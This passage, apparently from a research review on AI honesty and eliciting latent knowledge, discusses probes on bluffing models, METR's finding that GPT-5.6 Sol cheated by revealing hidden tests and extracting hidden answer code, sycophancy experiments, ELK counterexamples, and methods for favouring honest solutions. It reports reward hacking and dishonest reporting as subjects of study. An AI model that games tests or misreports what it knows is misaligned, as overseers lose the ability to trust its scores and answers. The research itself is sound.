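A wrong verdict is dishonest only if it differs from the model's own best estimate. A collapsed model might instead have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart. To investigate which had happened, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe that they fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning and then left unchanged.

The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle in ten collapsed models trained on the easier puzzles, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. These models hardly ever answered "underivable" any more, but their activations still contained most of the information needed to do so.

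The probe's scores had shifted. With its original cut-off, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in line with the models' wrong answers. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represent the truth but no longer report it. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the information separating derivable from underivable puzzles survives in the activations despite the collapse. If the probe's score represented the model's confidence that a puzzle is derivable, the shift could mean that training had changed that confidence as well as its answers.

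Wen and colleagues had less success with a probe. They adapted a method that had detected planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own models after RLHF. The method was originally based on two short exchanges about whether the model was a helpful AI, while the Datalog probe learned from the task itself, so the two results are compatible and the failure doesn't show that the information was missing.

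### A score that depends on how cheating counts

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a high score can differ from a legitimate solution. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

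| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

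The figures show that an evaluator who looked only at scores would greatly overestimate what the model can do by permitted means. They don't show how it came to cheat, because METR tested the model's behaviour and didn't measure the effect of a particular training reward. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can also influence how often a model cheats. Because the model exploited software here, the results also provide little evidence about whether it has learned to predict people's judgement.

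### Four explanations for the same wrong answer

Training may produce a model that gives convincing wrong answers for several reasons, and each suggests a different experiment. The wrong answer may have earned more reward. The model may have been unable to produce the right answer. It may have found the wrong answer first and stopped trying alternatives. Or both answers may have earned the same reward, in which case the network's inductive bias, such as a preference for simple solutions, determined which one it learned.

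| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer earned more | Reward correctness, and change nothing else | The model learns the right answer |
| The right answer was beyond the model | Reward correctness, then supply missing information or skills | The model fails until it has them |
| Exploration found the wrong answer first | Keep the rewards, but start from a model that already gives the right answer | The model keeps giving it |
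| Both fitted equally well, and inductive bias chose | Make sure that both earn the same reward and are within reach, then test where they differ | Repeated runs mostly favour the same answer |

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment in the first row as a check. When they rewarded actual correctness, both models became more accurate, and people approved far fewer of their wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. So the reward was an important cause of the problem, and the models were able to produce at least some correct answers. Similarly, OpenAI fixed the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object by making the difference between a real and an apparent grasp visible to the evaluators.

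For the stories, lack of information was probably just as important, since most of the shortened passages did not contain the answer. But Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, so the improvement they saw could have come from the language model finding the answer, the reward model recognising it, or both. Giving the full story to only one of them would separate these explanations.

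The Datalog experiments provide the best evidence on exploration. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on the harder puzzles and rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to rewards of b = 0.6 and r = 0.831. Three runs from this model ended at 78% to 82% honesty. Three runs that had used those rewards from the start ended at 20% to 47%, although by then their success rate was about as high. In these runs, attempts eventually earned more reward than bluffs, but by then the models made too few attempts to recover quickly.

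Even here, exploration was only one cause. The wrong answer also earned more at first, because an attempt earned 0.55 on average at a success rate of 0.66, while a bluff earned 0.6. The lottery runs below the threshold are simpler to explain, because bluffing earned more throughout.

Inductive bias did influence these runs. In the model trained on the easier puzzles, an update on a derivable puzzle initially shifted the verdict on underivable ones almost as much, as if the network were adjusting a single preference for one word. The rewards for derivable puzzles did not require this. Adjusting one preference is plausibly a simple way to change a network's behaviour, but the effect was temporary when honest attempts earned more reward, and the network was not choosing between two equally rewarded solutions.

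Only such a choice is direct evidence for simplicity bias, and none of the experiments on RLHF, bluffing or cheating provides one. The picture experiments with several equally valid cues do, since the networks still preferred colour. For the code checker, the equivalent would be to train many copies on snippets that the engineer judges correctly, confirm that a little further training on true labels lets them find the faults she misses, and then test the copies as they were before that further training on those faults. The experiments with probes on quirky models came close to this, and the probes mostly learned the truth, but a linear probe can learn far fewer solutions than a whole language model.

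## Methods for favouring the honest solution

Developers can try to make honest answers more likely without knowing which solution their network would learn by default. They can collect better labels, add a penalty that is larger for a simulator than for an honest reporter, change what the network has to specify, or train many networks and pick one. Researchers have tested some of these methods on small models, but others are only theoretical.

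### Labels from a better process

If the ordinary labels come from an engineer in a hurry, a slower process can correct some of them. For instance, a team with a debugger and AI assistants might spend a day on each of a few hundred hard code snippets. When the team correctly overrules the engineer, a model that predicts her verdict gets the new label wrong, while an honest reporter that can find the fault gets it right. In 2021, Christiano suggested that training might need only about a tenth as many corrected cases as easy ones.

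But a model that predicts the team's verdict would match all of these labels too. Christiano and colleagues follow this problem through several improvements to the labelling of the imaginary vault.

In the first round, the vault's operator tries to fool the onlookers and supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that predicts what somebody who had checked all 100 would answer still matches the operator's label. That reporter would fail only on an attack that relies on physics nobody knows, and the operator can't deliberately stage such an attack.

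AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, generously, that the assistants are honest and speed up science as much as possible. Even so, training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training an assistant to explain it. For example, they suggest that a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. They want a method that needs little more compute than ordinary training, and within that limit people might never learn everything the predictor has learned.

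A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, does not use the explanations. It searches for the change to people's understanding of the world that would best help them predict the footage, and people then use this improved understanding to answer questions. But the understanding that best predicts the footage may no longer include anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case someone who adopted it could predict every pixel without being able to say where the diamond is.

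These counterexamples describe the worst case, and better labels are still worth having. A model that simulates the labelling process gives wrong answers only where the process does, so each improvement to the process reduces the model's errors. Predicting a process that includes powerful AI assistants might also be harder than answering honestly, although nobody has shown that it is.

Developers could avoid relying on human judgement by building a simulated vault in which they know the position of every object. But making the simulation realistic enough is difficult. If it isn't, a reporter could learn to answer honestly about the simulated vault and still predict human answers about the real one.

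### Telling the model who is judging

Mistaken labels do less damage if the model is given a description of the evaluator that produced them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) put this description in every training prompt. After training, they described a better evaluator than any in the training prompts and tested whether the model's answers improved to match.

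In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on politically slanted responses. Each response followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the prompt named the profile. At test time, the prompt used a new label, "UNBIASED". Another language model then judged whether the answers to paired requests from opposite political sides were equally good.

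The other experiment used reinforcement learning. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether it was correct. The basic reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt included its value as a percentage. At test time, the percentage in the prompt was 0%. Both experiments included a model trained without labels and one trained with randomly shuffled labels, to check whether any extra text in the prompt would have the same effect.

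| Model | Even-handedness | Wrong sums accepted (false-positive rate) | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels clearly helped in both experiments. But in the political experiment they only partly repaired damage that the training itself had done, since the original model was considerably more even-handed when given the same "UNBIASED" instruction. The original model also refused more often. The model that wrote the slanted responses and the model that judged the results came from the same family, so Harris and colleagues treat the measured gains as only a rough indication.

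On the sums, the average combines two very different outcomes, since six of the nine training runs learned to follow the label and the other three remained sycophantic. The task was also easier than it may appear, because accepting a wrong sum earned less reward than rejecting it whenever s was below 1. Training had therefore already included evaluators who rewarded honesty, and the 0% label only extended a pattern the model had learned. If s was spread evenly over its range, a model without labels would have earned the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for rejecting it, so training would have done little to improve it.

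The developers of the code checker would have to write something like "this reviewer never misses a fault", although every label came from reviewers who do miss faults. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) considers a version of this problem in which each label carries a number n for how careful the evaluator was. A model that always answers like one fairly careful evaluator cannot fit these labels, because it would not reproduce the mistakes of the careless ones. But the simplest way to fit them is probably to model how they were produced. If such a model were given a number for an evaluator far more careful than any in the data, it might treat the number as a typing error.

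Harris and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this would happen, because one-digit sums and slanted articles are easy to check, and the models presumably knew what a correct or balanced answer looked like before training.

### Penalties on the reporter

Instead of changing the labels, developers can change what training minimises:

total = loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the labels are perfect, only the penalty can separate the honest reporter from the simulator, and it has to depend on how they compute their answers. A penalty on complexity would work only if translation took fewer bits than simulation, so Christiano and colleagues look for other differences.

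**Computation time.** To predict a person's answer, a simulator has to infer from the footage what the person would believe. An honest reporter can look up results the predictor has already computed. A more powerful predictor has done more of this computation, so the honest reporter's speed advantage might last as AI systems improve.

The advantage disappears if the training questions are too easy. Simulating a person's reasoning then takes the same amount of computation however large the predictor becomes, while an honest reporter may have to consult many of the predictor's variables, which could number 10 trillion. Harder questions help only if the predictor can answer them. Neither reporter could read an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues think a cleverly designed set of questions might still give the honest reporter a large enough advantage, but they leave this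 open.

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. A simulator needs the finished footage, while an honest reporter can use earlier results. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The honest reporter can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen will rip on camera. Penalising all the computation behind the variables a reporter reads would therefore seem to favour honesty.

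This fails when the order is reversed. Suppose a very competent robber tampers with the camera first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. From then on, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can reduce its penalty by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Here, it will say the diamond is safe.

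**Penalising reporters that work with other predictors.** An honest reporter interprets the variables of one predictor. It might detect a diamond by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, which would produce nonsense if another predictor used those variables differently. A simulator reads only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Developers could penalise any reporter that also works with other predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsensical answers if they didn't match what it expected. The check takes few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, as it would be if it applied the same short physical laws to a vast number of atoms.

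**Inconsistency.** Two plans for the vault may be almost identical, except that the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A simulator reports tampering only in the first case, and a person who compares the two answers may become suspicious. Christiano and colleagues relate this to a result in complexity theory about provers, which try to convince a much weaker judge that a claim is true. Two provers who can't communicate can convince the judge of far more than one prover can, because it's hard for them to keep a false story consistent when neither knows what the judge has asked the other. Similarly, a simulator that must keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons might need more computation than an honest reporter.

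A false story may pass every check people can apply. How hard it is to find depends mainly on how people reason, not on the size of the predictor, so for a large enough predictor, finding it could take less work than translation. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from watertight. At the time, Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%.

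### What the prize competition added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal could win a prize by surviving the counterexamples already on the Center's list, so winning did not mean that it solved the problem. In a review covering about 90% of the proposals, the Center found a difficulty with every family of proposals it described.

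Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary even when the footage is identical, as an honest reporter's sometimes would. But a simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the scenarios that fit the footage.

Random stories are of little use, so other entrants proposed training a second AI system to perform some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations, with the help of the reporter's answers. Training could then produce a code in which the phrasing of an answer carries the information. Restricting the reporter to a few fixed phrases would prevent this, but the code could instead use details people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

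Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might put up the fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter of a second, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything in the vault has changed since the ninth attempt, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". It is difficult, however, to define a small change in terms of the predictor's activations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting a "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes the situation they describe.

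Several entrants wanted to train a long series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. The first predictor would be simple enough for honesty to be the easiest solution, and every later reporter would need only a small adjustment. The Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of predicting, such as tracking whole objects where it used to track single cells. The new method may contribute little to the predictions at first, but an honest reporter needs a complete set of translation rules for it straight away. It may be easier to add a simulator for that part, which would leave the reporter honest about some things and not others.

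Other proposals would detect a simulator by the model of people it must contain. This fails if the simulator is scrambled so that nobody can extract that model or adapt it to other tasks. A scrambled simulator could still be simpler than an honest reporter.

Nearly all of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler or faster than translating. If so, a simulator can add dice, codes or scrambling and still be simpler or faster than the honest reporter. But in a language model that already uses human concepts, simulating and translating might be about equally complex and take about as long, so the additions could make the simulator more complex or slower than the honest reporter. The competition therefore provides little evidence about whether these penalties would work on today's language models, though it does give good reason not to rely on the penalties for systems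 whose concepts are very unlike ours.

### Making translation pay for itself

Christiano's earlier proposal, from 2021, tries to remove the difference in complexity between answering honestly and predicting the evaluator. In his illustration, answering honestly adds 10,000 bits to a world model of N bits, while predicting the evaluator adds only 1,000. He hoped to recover the 10,000 bits because the model of people already specifies much of the same language.

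His solution is a network with two outputs, or heads, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the evaluator's answers. The developers assemble a set of questions that people answer correctly, so the two heads should agree on them. They then imagine filling in the network's parameters at random in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest repeatedly until the two heads agree on the whole set.

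The requirement to agree saves bits because it rules out most of the possibilities. Picking one of 1,024 options takes 10 bits. If a condition rules out seven in every eight, 128 options remain, and picking one of those takes only 7 bits. Christiano supposes that just one in 2^10,000 of the possible models of people would use language in a way that matches the honest head. Requiring agreement then saves 10,000 bits:

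| Stage | What it specifies | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | half of the world model and both heads | N/2 + 11,000 |
| Second | the other half, given that the heads agree | N/2 − 10,000 |
| Total | | N + 1,000 |

A plain simulator also takes N + 1,000 bits, so the honest head now adds no bits to the total. The heads can always be made to agree by copying one into the other, so requiring agreement never saves more bits than the honest head originally needed. The proposal can therefore remove the simulator's advantage, but it can't make the honest solution simpler than the simulator.

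To break the tie, Christiano added labels from a better process, including some that correct the ordinary evaluator, and supposed that predicting this process takes 2,000 bits. A network could pair a head that predicts the better process with one that predicts the ordinary evaluator. Because the two would already agree on easy questions, requiring agreement would save few bits. If it saved fewer than 1,000, the pair would need more than N + 1,000 bits, and the network that fits all the labels with the fewest bits would have an honest head. Christiano called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and thought the details were unlikely to hold up.

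### Other uses for the same saving

Hubinger (2021) worked on the details with Christiano and reported problems with them in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He first asks whether the proposal is needed at all, and finds it quite plausible that an honest model could reuse the language contained in its model of people, though it might not be able to. If the network predicts people neuron by neuron, it may hold no rules of language in a usable form. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, it may include their mistakes, and an honest head that copied the reasoning would copy those too.

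His most serious objection to the original proposal is that the first stage can impose a different condition on the second stage from the intended one. For example, it could require the second stage to correctly predict half of every training input from the other half. Very few world models can do this, so the requirement saves an enormous number of bits. It also determines most of what the network needs to know about people, including how they use language. Adding the intended condition would then save hardly any more bits, so the honest head would again require extra ones. The proposal's count also omits the bits needed to specify which parts of the network to leave for the second stage.

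Hubinger's repair requires the heads to agree on every possible input, not just the training data, so that the condition contains no information about that data. But people are wrong about some inputs, and an honest head should disagree with them there. The condition therefore has to apply only to questions that people should be able to understand, and the obvious way to check this is to use the network's model of people. The network can then satisfy the condition by modelling people who understand nothing, because the condition never applies and the heads never have to agree. The saving in complexity is then lost. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the repaired version unless developers can define a set of basic factual questions without referring to a model of people.

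A network could also make agreement easier by changing how it models people's choices. For example, questions about somebody who had lived for a million years might be very hard to answer correctly. A network that models people as never choosing to live that long avoids those questions and still fits the training data. Hubinger finds a way to roughly double the penalty for this kind of evasion, which would be enough in some cases but not all.

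A commenter on Hubinger's article raised the broader difficulty that some questions have many honest answers. Unlike "How many chairs are in this room?", the question "How should I design a chair?" has no single honest answer, and choosing among the possible ones depends on what the asker cares about. An honest head might need to predict people to answer such questions well. Hubinger hopes that a model trained to be honest about narrow questions would also be honest about open ones.

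The exchange is theoretical, and every quantity in it is an assumption. Its most useful result is probably the warning that rewarding a network for satisfying a condition doesn't control how the network satisfies it, and the simplest way may not involve answering honestly.

### Training many solutions and choosing one

Developers who can't control which solution a network learns could train many networks and force them to differ. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) do this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* by penalising networks for being sensitive to the same features. Training the same network from different random starting points is not enough, since the copies usually rely on the same easy cue. Changing the activation function can shift a network towards another cue, but developers would have to know which change to make.

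Their method calculates how each network's output would change if each of its input features increased slightly. This list of sensitivities is the network's input gradient, ∇g. The networks train together to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss of network i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different networks and all training examples h. Suppose there are only two features. If two networks both rely on the first, each has a gradient of (1, 0), and the product is 1. If one of them switches to the second feature, its gradient becomes (0, 1), and the product falls to 0. The switch costs nothing in ordinary loss if the second feature predicts the labels equally well.

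To test this, Teney and colleagues extended the pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph by adding a house number and an item of clothing. All four blocks predicted the label in training. In each test, only one block still predicted it, so a network that ignored that block would be right half the time.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
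| 32 ordinary networks, best on each test | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 96 networks with the penalty, best on each test | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary network trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All the ordinary networks relied on the digit. With the penalty, some networks learned each of the other blocks, although none quite matched a network trained on that block alone.

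The gains were smaller on real photographs. In one dataset, the networks had to recognise activities such as climbing, but the training pictures showed people climbing rocks and the test pictures showed them climbing ice. The accuracy of the best of 64 networks rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. A simpler penalty on the size of the gradients reached 67.0%, so making the networks differ added almost nothing to the best result on this task.

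"Best" here means best on the test pictures, whose labels the researchers used to choose the network. Teney and colleagues say explicitly that this choice requires information from outside the training data. Researchers can't make it with an ordinary held-out test, because the same photographs and labels would also suit a task of recognising places, for which the networks that looked at the background would be the right ones.

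Choosing an honest network from several trained ones is still much easier than training one to be honest. If one of 64 code checkers were honest and the rest simulated the engineer's judgement, a few correctly labelled snippets that she gets wrong might be enough to identify the honest one. A small team could label that many very carefully, but could never do the same for a whole training set. Letting the networks vote would be riskier, because if simulators are easier to learn, they will cast most of the votes. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about selecting reporters that agree with one another.

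The method also has to produce an honest network, but the penalty compares networks only on the training examples. On easy code, an honest checker and an evaluation simulator may respond to the same changes, since an obvious fault affects both whether the code is correct and whether the engineer thinks it is. Their gradients would then be nearly identical, and the penalty would treat them as the same solution. It should be better at separating either of them from a network that only looks for comments.

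### Giving hard examples more weight

A less drastic approach is to show the network more of the examples it would otherwise learn last. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) arrived at this approach in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* by studying sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent. Before each step, it moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss and calculates the gradient there. This steers training away from solutions where a small change to the parameters would greatly increase the loss. The researchers prove that, in a simplified model of a language model's attention layers, sharpness-aware minimisation learns easy and hard features more evenly early in training than ordinary gradient descent does.

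A version of this variant for language models took over six times as long as ordinary training, so Gangavarapu and colleagues looked for a faster way to get the same effect. They briefly trained a small model with 70 million parameters on 262,000 mathematics problems and recorded how quickly its loss fell on each one. About 38% of the problems were in a group that the model learned slowly. They then fine-tuned four larger models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on data that included extra copies of these problems, and accuracy on mathematics tests rose by up to 18% in relative terms.

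Extra copies of randomly chosen problems made little difference, and extra copies of easy ones made the results worse. The improvement therefore came from the choice of problems, not from longer training. This doesn't prove that a weaker simplicity bias caused the improvement, since training on harder problems could help in other ways.

For the code checker, this method would probably discourage crude shortcuts such as trusting well-commented code, because a network is slow to learn the snippets that contradict a shortcut. It can't distinguish honesty from simulation when both fit every label, however many copies of a snippet the developers add. It could even do harm, because a snippet that the engineer has mislabelled may also be slow to learn, and copying it would give her mistake more weight. Filtering out doubtful labels first would reduce this risk, but the developers would do better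 to correct the labels of hard snippets through a more careful process and then copy those snippets.
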